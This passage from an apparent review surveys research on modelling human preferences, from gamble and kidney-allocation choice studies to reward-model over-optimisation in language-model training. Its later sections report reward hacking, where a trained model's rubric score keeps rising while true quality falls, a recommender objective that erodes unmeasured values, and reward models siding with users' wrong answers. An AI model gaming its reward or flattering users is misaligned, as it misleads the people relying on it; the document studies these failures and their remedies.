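Context clearly helped with the alternative-fuel cars but made little or no difference elsewhere. For hotels, dividing people into groups improved the ranking about ten times as much as adding context did.

The hotel data also can't show what caused the effects. People booked more expensive hotels when the hotels in their search results had more stars, but someone who wants a luxury hotel will probably search for one, so the menu may reflect the person's taste instead of changing it. Tomlinson and Benson acknowledge that their findings are correlations.

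When a menu has only two options, a context effect can be indistinguishable from a fixed utility function that is nonlinear. Suppose the weight on rent is θ + a(x + y)/2, where x and y are the two flats' rents. The difference in utility is this weight times (x − y), which equals (θx + ax²/2) − (θy + ay²/2), the difference between two values that each depend on one flat alone. A renter who seems to care more about rent when both flats are expensive may instead mind each extra $100 more as a flat's rent rises, regardless of the other flat.

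### Nearly ten thousand choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, could separate these possibilities because they collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They then fitted a series of neural networks, each with fewer restrictions than the one before.

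The most restricted network followed expected utility theory. It could learn any curve for how much people value an amount of money, but had to weight each outcome by its true probability. The second followed prospect theory and could also learn a curve for how people perceive probabilities. The third could calculate a gamble's value in any way, but only using information about that gamble. The last could use everything about both gambles at once.

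| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted use of both gambles | 84.81% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |

The researchers compared the models mainly by squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble. By that measure, letting the network use any function to value each gamble separately improved on prospect theory by more than prospect theory improved on expected utility. Letting it use both gambles together brought the largest improvement. A curve or an interaction within one gamble can't explain this gain, because the previous network could already represent those.

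Overall, the unrestricted network made about 14% fewer mistakes than prospect theory in predicting the majority's choice, though prospect theory was already right on more than four problems in five.

Peterson and colleagues found that the gain came mostly from letting the value of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble. Their mixture of theories model does this with two curves for money and two for probability, and how much each curve counts depends on both gambles. One of the money curves gives losses extra weight, while the other treats gains and losses alike. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model doesn't use the curves and predicts a fixed rate of mistakes. This suggests that some of the context effect depends on how easily people can see which gamble is better, and has little to do with what they want.

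The mixture also predicted individuals somewhat better than prospect theory did, with a squared error of 0.058 against 0.063.

Theories written by people beat the neural networks when the amount of data was typical of earlier studies. The networks overtook them only as the number of problems grew. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple.

### Interactions in moral choices

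*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a driverless car should kill if it could not avoid a fatal crash. Each of these decisions was between two groups of pedestrians. The paper started with an additive model, which gave a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and subtracted a penalty from a group if saving it meant swerving or if its members were crossing illegally.

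With 22 weights, this additive model predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions. A neural network with over 3,000 weights predicted 76.8%. Agrawal and colleagues looked for dilemmas where the two disagreed most, and added terms to the additive model until it also reached 76.8%. A table that records the majority's answer to every dilemma would score 80.4%, which is slightly too high as a ceiling because the researchers tested the table on the same answers they used to build it. With that score as the ceiling and a coin toss as the naive rule, the additive model was 84% complete and the final model 88%.

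The additive model made some serious errors that its average accuracy did not show. In one dilemma, the car could stay in its lane and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. The model's penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the extra value it gave the person. It therefore predicted that 70% of people would choose to kill the person, but only 30% did. People seem to follow a separate rule that humans come before animals. Adding this rule and five similar ones, such as young before old, raised overall accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

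The researchers ran three new experiments to check that the subtler patterns were not artifacts of the data. In one, people chose whether to save a child or an old adult, and chose between the same two with another adult added to each side. An additive model predicts no difference, because the added adults cancel out. People treated the two choices alike when the child was crossing legally. But when the child was crossing illegally, they were generally less willing to save the child's side if it included an adult, perhaps because they thought an adult should know better. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant.

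In another experiment, people chose whether to save a person or a dog. They saved the person 11% to 28% less often when that person was a criminal, so even the rule of saving humans over animals has an exception.

### Who should get the kidney

The Moral Machine results pool millions of people, so they give little evidence of how consistent any one person is. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies kept 52 participants. Each patient had five attributes, including years of life gained, years on the waiting list and number of elderly dependents. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session among dozens of others, often with the two patients' left and right positions swapped.

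People gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three divisive pairs. Only five of the 52 people answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

Haste doesn't seem to be why people change their answers. On one divisive pair of patients, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds over the rest. People changed their answers more often when an additive model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. The logit formula predicts this even for someone with fixed weights.

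Boerstler and colleagues suspect that people also change the rule they use. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. When the researchers generated the answers from a fixed lexicographic rule, agreement was 88.6%. But those generated answers contained none of the random errors people make, which would lower agreement even if a person's rule stayed the same. A fairer comparison would add random errors to the generated answers at the rate people make them.

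In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about choices between patients. Ten used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others counted dependents only if the children or the patient were young. One participant described giving waiting time more weight in one comparison than in another because the patients were more alike in other respects, which is a context effect.

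Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about an attribute while explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then used them as a sign of quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments. The interviews probably overstate how unsettled people are, because Keswani and colleagues deliberately reused two pairs that had produced unstable answers before.

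A model can predict choices well without capturing any of this reasoning. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a model to the data from both of Boerstler's studies that can learn thresholds and let one attribute change the effect of another. It correctly predicted 90% of held-out choices in each study, while ordinary logistic regression, which adds up weighted attributes, correctly predicted 90% and 89%.

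In the richer model for one participant, extra years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents, and the first dependent mattered much more than the second. The model's accuracy for that person was 78%, compared with 76% for logistic regression. The researchers also invented five decision-makers who were designed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts. Even for them, the richer model was only four points more accurate, at 89% compared with 85%.

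### Telling complex preferences from unsettled ones

When someone's answers don't fit a simple model, there are three possible explanations. The person may have a stable preference that depends on many things, including the menu. They may have had no preference until someone asked, and constructed one from whatever came to mind. Or they may have a simple preference and answer with some random error. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right after one round of questions, but they can if they repeat the questions and change one thing at a time.

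| Explanation | Repeat the question unchanged | Change the menu, then change it back | Randomly vary the earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable but complex | The answer stays the same | The answer switches and switches back | No effect |
| Constructed when asked | Answers agree more within a day than across weeks | The new answer may stick | Groups answer differently |
| Simple, with random error | Answers vary equally over short and long gaps | No more switching than on plain repeats | Groups answer alike on average |

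Real people may show some of each pattern. The changed answers about kidneys look at least partly like random error, since they cluster on close calls. In the interviews, some people constructed a view as they talked. Random error can't explain the Moral Machine interactions, because the researchers predicted them and found most of them again in new participants. But those experiments compared groups, so they don't show whether any one person would respond the same way next month.

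Wavering can also be a sign of indifference. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who thinks two patients equally deserving might pick either one on different days and still be following a consistent rule. Giving one patient an extra year of life would help test for indifference. An indifferent person should then choose that patient almost every time, while someone torn between two considerations may keep wavering.

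The right remedy depends on why people's answers change. If the problem is random error, a learner can ask again and average the answers. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's views on kidney allocation repeatedly over time, to separate deeply held views from fleeting ones. If preferences are stable but complex, the learner needs a richer model and more varied menus. If people construct their preferences when asked, more data will show how each wording and each earlier question shifts the answer, but not which answer the learner should act on when 72% of people choose a programme under one description and 22% choose it under another.

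## Whether models of choice carry over to new options

A learner fits its model to choices people have already made, then applies it to new options. Researchers usually test a model on held-out choices of the same kind as those used to fit it, which reveals little about how well it predicts choices when the options or setting differ. A few studies have tested this directly by fitting a model in one setting and predicting choices in another.

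### Transfer error

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, gathered data on 44 groups of people, or pools, from 14 published papers, one of which covered 30 countries and supplied 30 of the pools. People in every pool had stated the guaranteed amount of money they valued as much as a lottery with two possible prizes. The researchers fitted each model to one pool and used it to predict the answers in another. They call the size of the prediction errors in the new pool the model's transfer error.

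Some pools are hard for any model to predict, because people in them value the same lottery very differently. To allow for this, Andrews and colleagues also calculate

normalised transfer error = transfer error / lowest error of any tested method when fitted to the new pool itself

Suppose a model fitted in one country has a typical error of $6 in another, and the best method fitted to the second country's data has an error of $4. The normalised transfer error is the ratio of the two, 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that using data from elsewhere did not reduce accuracy.

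The study compared economic theories, including expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, with two flexible machine learning methods. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree groups lotteries by criteria such as whether the larger prize exceeds $50, then predicts the same value for every lottery in a group.

When the researchers fitted and tested the models within the same pool, the random forest had a lower error than either theory in 38 of the 44 pools, but the average error of cumulative prospect theory was only 6% larger than the forest's.

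The models' ranking reversed when they were tested on a different pool from the one used to fit them. Across the 1,892 ways to fit on one of the 44 pools and test on another, the middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two methods transferred equally well at their best, but when they transferred badly, the random forest's errors were much larger.

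Andrews and colleagues prove that these forecast intervals have at least an 81% chance of containing the score for a further pool. This is below 90% because the next pool may be unlike any of the 44. The proof also assumes that the next pool comes from the same source as the others, so it doesn't cover forecasts of what people will do after a change nobody has tried. Prospect theory kept its advantage in the worst cases when the researchers relaxed this assumption. The gap narrowed when they fitted the models to three pools instead of one.

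### New people and new lotteries

A new pool can differ from the old one in its people, its lotteries or both. To separate the two effects, Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 30 countries, where almost everyone had valued the same 27 lotteries. The forecast intervals for transfer error were practically identical for all the methods. This suggests that the random forest predicted about as well as prospect theory for new people, and that the difficulty in predicting for new pools came mainly from new lotteries.

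In the paper's example, a model learns only that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. It then has to predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise. A decision tree trained on that one answer predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10. Expected utility theory uses the answer to estimate how much people dislike risk, and predicts just under $11. If people in another country value the original lottery at $4, both models still predict $3 for it and are equally wrong.

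The real data show the same pattern. In three of the pools, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the researchers fitted the models to one of these pools, the forest's transfer error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in all other cases. A forest trained on only one pair of prizes cannot learn how people respond to larger or smaller ones.

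The forest's greater flexibility may not explain why it fails, because prospect theory is also quite flexible on such lotteries. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a measure of this called restrictiveness. Researchers generate random patterns of answers and check how closely a model can fit them. A score of 0 means the model can fit any pattern, and a score of 1 means it does no better than a crude baseline. Prospect theory scores only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so it might have fitted many other patterns nearly as well. Its 95% completeness on these lotteries is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, and weaker than its success on new lotteries.

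Prospect theory is still wrong about people in some ways. For example, it values each gamble separately, but the large 2021 online study of gambles found that how people value a gamble also depends on the alternative. A model can be wrong about how a person chooses and still be a safer guide to new options than a more accurate, flexible one. Prospect theory at least assumes that more money is better and that a lottery is worth something between its smallest and largest prize.

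A model with the wrong structure can be applied to new options as readily as one with the right structure. A linear model fitted to the Sydney commuters' answers, for example, would make equally confident predictions about rents far outside the range they saw. Economists have also had decades to work out which structure suits gambles, while developers of reward models have no comparable theory of how people judge chatbot answers.

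Liang mentions one similar result outside the laboratory. Gechter and colleagues found in 2019 that models with an explicit economic structure produced better recommendations than flexible methods for cash transfer programmes in new places. But Liang cautions that more studies are needed to establish how general this advantage is.

### Giving a theory to a machine learning system

A learner can use both a theory and a flexible method. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on a 2018 competition to predict choices between gambles. Entrants received data on 210 choice problems and had to predict how people would choose in 60 new ones. Some problems hid the odds, and people faced each problem repeatedly and eventually learned how their choices had turned out. The organisers received 20 models.

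The winner relied on a theory called BEAST, short for "best estimate and sampling tools". *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes BEAST as combining sensitivity to average payouts with a partly biased process of mental sampling, in which people imagine a few ways a gamble might turn out. A gamble that usually beats the alternative therefore has an advantage even if the average payouts are equal.

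The inputs to the winning model, later named BEAST-GB, include the payoffs and probabilities, BEAST's forecast for the problem, and 13 features derived from BEAST's mechanisms, such as how likely one gamble is to pay more than the other. The model then uses gradient boosting, which builds a prediction from small decision trees, adding them one at a time and fitting each to the remaining errors. Since BEAST's forecast is already an input, the trees mostly have to correct its errors. The final predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's.

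Plonsky and colleagues score a model by its equivalent number of observations, the number of people a researcher would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's better than the model does. The winning model scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no psychological theory came 16th with 15.2. With data on only 210 problems, theory improved predictions much more than machine learning did.

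The choice of theory mattered too. The researchers tested several on 48 new problems with known odds and no feedback, first alone and then as an input to a random forest:

| Theory | Equivalent observations, alone | Equivalent observations, as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with random error | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without random error | 0.97 | 6.13 |
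| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

The priority heuristic predicted worse than a single person's choice would have, partly because it gives a definite answer to every problem, while people are usually divided. All the theories did better as inputs to the random forest, but the forest couldn't make up for a poor theory.

BEAST's lead over prospect theory also depends on which gambles researchers use. Prospect theory does very well on gambles constructed systematically by hand, but BEAST matches or beats it when researchers select gambles at random and use the models to predict the choices of new people.

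In the published version of the work, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested BEAST-GB on two larger datasets. It predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of psychological models, so starting with a theory helped even with plenty of data. In notes on a talk Plonsky gave under the same title, Bronevetsky (2025) puts BEAST-GB's completeness at 96.2%.

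BEAST-GB also carried over to experiments it had not been fitted to. According to Bronevetsky, its predictions were slightly more accurate than those made by looking up how people chose between the same gambles in other experiments and assuming they would choose the same way again. Each experiment's participants and screen design affect its results, whereas a model fitted to many experiments averages over these effects.

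### When a network learns the dataset

A network trained on data from a single source can learn that source's quirks as if they were facts about people in general. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared the 2021 online data, which came from workers on Mechanical Turk, with a laboratory study of 446 people and 150 choice problems. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on both. The datasets had few problems in common, so they used the models' predictions to infer how behaviour differed.

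The table gives the typical gap, in percentage points, between the predicted and actual shares of people who chose a gamble. These figures are the square roots of the squared errors that Thomas and colleagues report.

| Model | Fitted to | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Random forest | Laboratory | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Neural network | Laboratory | 7.3 | 16.6 |
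| Random forest | Online | 12.0 | 10.1 |
| Neural network | Online | 11.7 | 10.0 |

The two neural networks had the same design, and both were first trained on artificial choices generated by BEAST. The one fitted to the laboratory data was the most accurate model on laboratory choices but the least accurate on online choices. More data didn't solve the problem, because the network fitted to the far larger online dataset still did worse on laboratory choices than the three models in the table fitted to the laboratory data. Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias.

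To find its cause, they looked at where the two networks disagreed. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better, especially when it stochastically dominated the other, meaning that it offered at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. A 90% chance of $20, for example, dominates an 80% chance of $20. In nearly all such problems, between 84% and 100% of people in the laboratory chose the dominant gamble, compared with 62% to 97% online.

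Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online workers were choosing less carefully, which is more likely than that they wanted less money. To test this, they added two numbers to the laboratory network. The first is the share of online workers who guess at random, estimated at 27.6%. The second makes the other workers' predicted choices less decisive by multiplying their log odds of choosing a gamble by 0.62.

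Suppose the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble. The second adjustment lowers this to about 86% for those who aren't guessing. Including the guessers, who split evenly, brings the overall prediction down to about 76%.

With these adjustments, the laboratory network's error on the online test problems fell from 16.6 points to 12.4, closing more than half of the gap in squared error between it and a network trained online. The researchers estimated the two numbers from the online choices, so the adjustments explain the difference after the fact but don't show that anyone could have predicted it. The remaining gap may reflect real differences in how the two groups choose, or carelessness that the two numbers don't capture.

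BEAST predicted the choices of online participants almost as badly as the neural network did. A good theory of how people value gambles can help predict choices between new gambles, but it can't predict how attentive a new group of people will be. A learner needs some data from the new group to estimate that, though perhaps only enough to fit one or two numbers.

### One model for many experiments

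Centaur, a model from 2025, is a large language model trained further on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. One entry describes a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, followed by the button a participant pressed. Others cover memory tests and weather forecasts made from tarot cards. Because Centaur takes a written description as input, researchers can apply it to almost any kind of new experiment without redesigning it.

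The developers tested Centaur on experiments that differed from its training data, including new kinds of experiment. It predicted people's behaviour well in all of them, while smaller models and models without the extra training did so in only some.

Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and others found that it could recall strings of up to 256 digits, whereas most people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and in some cases Centaur still predicted people's original answers better than specialised psychological models did. It may therefore rely partly on patterns in a participant's earlier responses, which would help in a new experiment only if the same patterns occurred there.

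It can be hard to judge how new a test really is. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, a 2026 study of how people learn logical concepts, points out that the usual test data contain new sequences of examples but mostly familiar concepts. The researchers had trained a network to imitate a psychological theory, as in the work with BEAST, and then tuned it on people's answers. To test it on new concepts, they looked separately at its predictions for 11 concepts that were absent from the tuning data. Tuning improved these predictions in all five training runs.

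### From conjoint surveys to real choices

Conjoint researchers face the problem of new options even when they report only the average effect of each attribute. De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai showed in 2022 that this average depends on the mix of profiles in the survey. Most surveys show every level of an attribute equally often, but the levels are rarely equally common among real options.

In the earlier example, a balcony appeals to renters on a quiet street and puts them off on a busy one. Suppose the effect is 15 percentage points either way. In a survey where half the flats are on quiet streets, the average effect is zero. Renters with the same preferences would show an average effect of +12 points in a suburb where 90% of streets are quiet, and −9 points in a city centre where only 20% are.

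De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai propose either showing people a realistic mix of profiles or reweighting the results afterwards to match a realistic mix. Reweighting requires enough data to estimate how the attributes interact, and it can't help with attribute levels the survey never included.

People may also choose differently when the choice is real. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto tested this in 2015 using Swiss towns that had once voted on citizenship applications. Residents received a leaflet describing the applicants before each vote, so the researchers knew what information voters had and how they voted. They surveyed a sample of Swiss citizens using similar descriptions, then compared the effects of the applicants' attributes with those in the real votes. The survey format in which people compared two applicants side by side came closest, with effects within about two percentage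 points of the real ones on average.

Few conjoint studies have been checked this well. But the researchers knew what voters had been told, because they took their attributes from the leaflets, and the applicants in the survey resembled those in the votes. A market researcher predicting demand for a new kind of product has to guess which attributes buyers will notice, and has no past purchases to compare with the survey answers.

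## What happens when an AI system optimises a simple model of preferences

When a program uses a model of a renter's preferences to find a flat, it picks the one with the highest score. Flats score highly partly because they suit the renter and partly because the model overrates them, so picking the highest score also favours flats that the model overrates. The model can therefore be right about most flats, which is enough to predict the renter's choices, and still be wrong about the one the program picks.

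Suppose the true values of flats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model's errors are unrelated to the true values and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors average zero over all flats, but the model overrates the highest-scoring of ten flats by 0.34 on average and the highest-scoring of 1,000 by 0.72. Searching more flats still helps the renter, because the true value of the chosen flat rises from 1.38 to 2.90 on average.

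Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one flat in a hundred has no windows and is very cheap as a result, and the model ignores windows. It scores the other 99% of flats correctly but gives any windowless flat the top score. A search of ten flats includes a windowless one about 10% of the time, and a search of 1,000 almost always does, so searching more flats makes the renter more likely to end up with a bad one.

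Training a language model on a reward model's scores has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. The ideal result multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If β is 0.5, overrating an answer by 1 makes it 7.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to correctly scored answers, and overrating it by 2 makes it 55 times as likely. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual measure of prediction error doesn't match this use of the scores. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a bound in which the reward model's error on its training data is multiplied by a factor that grows as the system's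 answers move away from that data.

### When the goal leaves out an attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of them, and the machine pursues that goal for as long as it can make progress.

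Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, so utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The system's goal includes only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement, which is harder. The starting values below are invented.

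| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score on the goal | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation helps at first, because the site started with too little revenue and engagement. But the system keeps making the same trade after it stops being worthwhile.

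Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising an incomplete goal eventually pushes utility below any given level, whichever attributes the goal includes. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must either be impossible or bring utility below that level. This holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns on the resources it uses, given some further technical assumptions. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the website example, the loss stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

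The theorem doesn't apply to a program that ranks existing flats by rent and commute, since ranking flats can't make them worse. It could apply to a developer who designs new flats to score well on the same model, because money saved on windows or sound insulation can go towards a lower rent. A survey of existing flats wouldn't show that windows matter to renters if every flat has them, because windows would then explain none of the renters' choices.

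The theorem also assumes that the machine optimises to the limit, and it doesn't predict how soon the harm begins.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's preferences a goal must contain before a very capable system can safely pursue it. In their simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

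information ≥ (1/a) × [s log₂(s/q) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − q))]

where q is the share of outcomes that are safe, s is the required chance of ending up with a safe one, and a is the chance that the system could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and the required chance is 50%. The part in square brackets is then about 4 bits. If the chance of being able to bring about a particular outcome is one in a million, the goal needs about 4 million bits. A comparison between two options provides at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 4 million comparisons.

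The number is so large because the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Knowing that a renter rejected a flat at $2,800 would not help predict whether they would accept an identical flat at $2,900. This is nearly the opposite of the bounded-complexity assumption. The theorem therefore shows what follows if preferences have no structure, but not whether that is the case. Marklund and colleagues extend it to clusters of outcomes with equal value, but the clusters' values are still independent of one another.

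They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a goal with very little information can improve on the starting point if the system optimises it only weakly.

### Low average error and bad results

A reward model could include every relevant attribute and still be unsafe to optimise. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Fluri and others that low average error in a learned reward does not, in general, guarantee low regret, which is the gap between a system's results and the best possible ones.

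A reward model with a small average error can still lead to large regret when a system maximises its score. Suppose true scores run from 0 to 0.9, and one in every 1,000 training answers is of a worthless kind with a true score of 0. If a reward model scores this kind at 1 and everything else correctly, its average error on the training data is only 0.001. But a system that maximises the model's score will always give the worthless answer, for a regret of 0.9.

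If the average error is ε and a kind of answer makes up a share p of the data, the model can be wrong about that kind by up to ε/p. For example, if worthless answers make up 0.1% of the data, cutting the average error to 0.0001 would limit the error on them to 0.1. A low enough average error is therefore safe when the possible answers are few and the data cover all of them. But a language model can produce so many answers that nearly all of them have a share close to zero, and no achievable average error would rule out a large mistake on one of them.

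This is a worst case, and training may never find the overrated answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that scoring errors on answers the starting model rarely gives have little effect on policy gradient training. This is the usual training method, and it gradually makes high-scoring answers more likely. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt. Its guarantee also weakens quickly as training continues, because the starting probability of the overrated answers has to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts.

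Some errors in a reward model even help training. If a mediocre answer is much more common at the start than the best one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer. A reward model that wrongly gives that answer a low score prevents this.

A reward model's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even when they adjusted accuracy to ignore errors that were probably harmless. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had found that higher accuracy tends to go with lower regret, but that this link can weaken when the test prompts differ from those the system later receives.

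### What happens in practice

Reward models often rely on features that usually accompany good answers but don't make them good. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favour an answer because the user suggested it. It took questions on which a reward model had favoured the correct answer, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, five reward models then favoured the user's answer between 22% and 55% of the time.

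Some newer reward models write out their reasons before choosing an answer, but the reasons can be wrong even when the choice is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used a separate language model to compare such reasons with critiques written by people. By this measure, the reasons were flawed in 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a smaller specialised model. The researchers had checked the judging model's reliability on only 49 examples.

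*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows the effect of stronger optimisation on a language model that was trained on medical questions and rewarded for meeting the criteria in a rubric. On a separate set of difficult health questions, the model's true quality peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then fell to about 28% while its rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, true quality fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

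An imperfect reward model doesn't always cause such a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that overrates every answer by the same amount. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the benefit of optimisation depends on the amount of feedback. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons made by a much larger reward model, which stood in for people. They then used the small models to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each new question. The largest achievable gain in true quality grew roughly like

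√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the system moves from its original answers. For a choice among N answers, K is about ln N − 1, so choosing among 8,192 gives a K of about 8.

If the gain were exactly proportional to this formula and K were large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

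The formula fitted the results well, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. The smallest dataset also covered only two prompts, while the largest covered 1,000, so some of the gain may have come from more varied prompts. The researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work.

### Remedies

**Varying attributes separately.** The renter in the earlier example requires both double glazing and good heating. Asking about a flat with only double glazing would show in one question that double glazing isn't enough, if the renter answers consistently. The method of Peng and colleagues creates such cases by swapping the attributes that a person did not name as reasons for a choice. It also asks people to compare single attributes, such as the size of two mushrooms. Using both kinds of information led to better rewards than using either alone. But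 if a renter mentions only the double glazing, because every flat they have seen with it also had good heating, the method would add false examples to its data.

**Features that depend on the situation.** *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) starts from the example of a kitchen robot that should keep its distance from a hot stove but can ignore a cold one. The person's concern for safety stays the same, but the importance of distance changes. The robot is therefore taught a "calibrated" version of each feature, such as distance from the stove, that takes the situation into account. To teach it, a person compares two scenes and says in which one the robot better respects that feature, ignoring everything else. The robot then learns from ordinary comparisons how much weight to give each calibrated feature.

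With simulated users, this method needed a tenth as many ordinary comparisons as the alternatives to reach the same accuracy. With only five to ten comparisons, its accuracy was up to 15% higher. The test favoured the method, because the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form the method assumes.

Twelve real people then each taught the robot two features, answering 100 questions about each. They rated the calibrated versions as closer to their own preferences than the original features, even when the robot had used only the first 25 answers. Ratings improved with 50 answers and then levelled off. Six of the 12 shared one general preference about how far a robot should keep a sharp utensil from a person, and the other six had five different variations of it. The study measured how well people thought the robot had understood them, but did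 not test what happened when a robot optimised the result. The method also needs someone to supply the list of features, so it can't fix an omission from that list.

In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) penalise a reward model during training when its scores correlate with features such as length, tone or agreement with the user. They report that the reward model was more accurate on unfamiliar data and that language models trained on its scores used such shortcuts less. *One Bias After Another* instead removed the direction inside each reward model that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. On one test, all five models then sided with the user less often, with one falling from 36.5% to 16.0%. On a set of maths questions, though, one model sided with the user more often, rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

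Removing one shortcut can also make a system rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens (short pieces of text) to 170, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test with open-ended questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left accuracy unchanged. The penalized model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't fall, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the answers would have considered the penalty a success.

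Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a correction to a reward model has removed a bias, shifted it elsewhere or gone too far, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The correction's effect also depends on which language model the developer then trains. They recommend optimising a language model against the corrected reward model and checking its new answers for changes in several features at once. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

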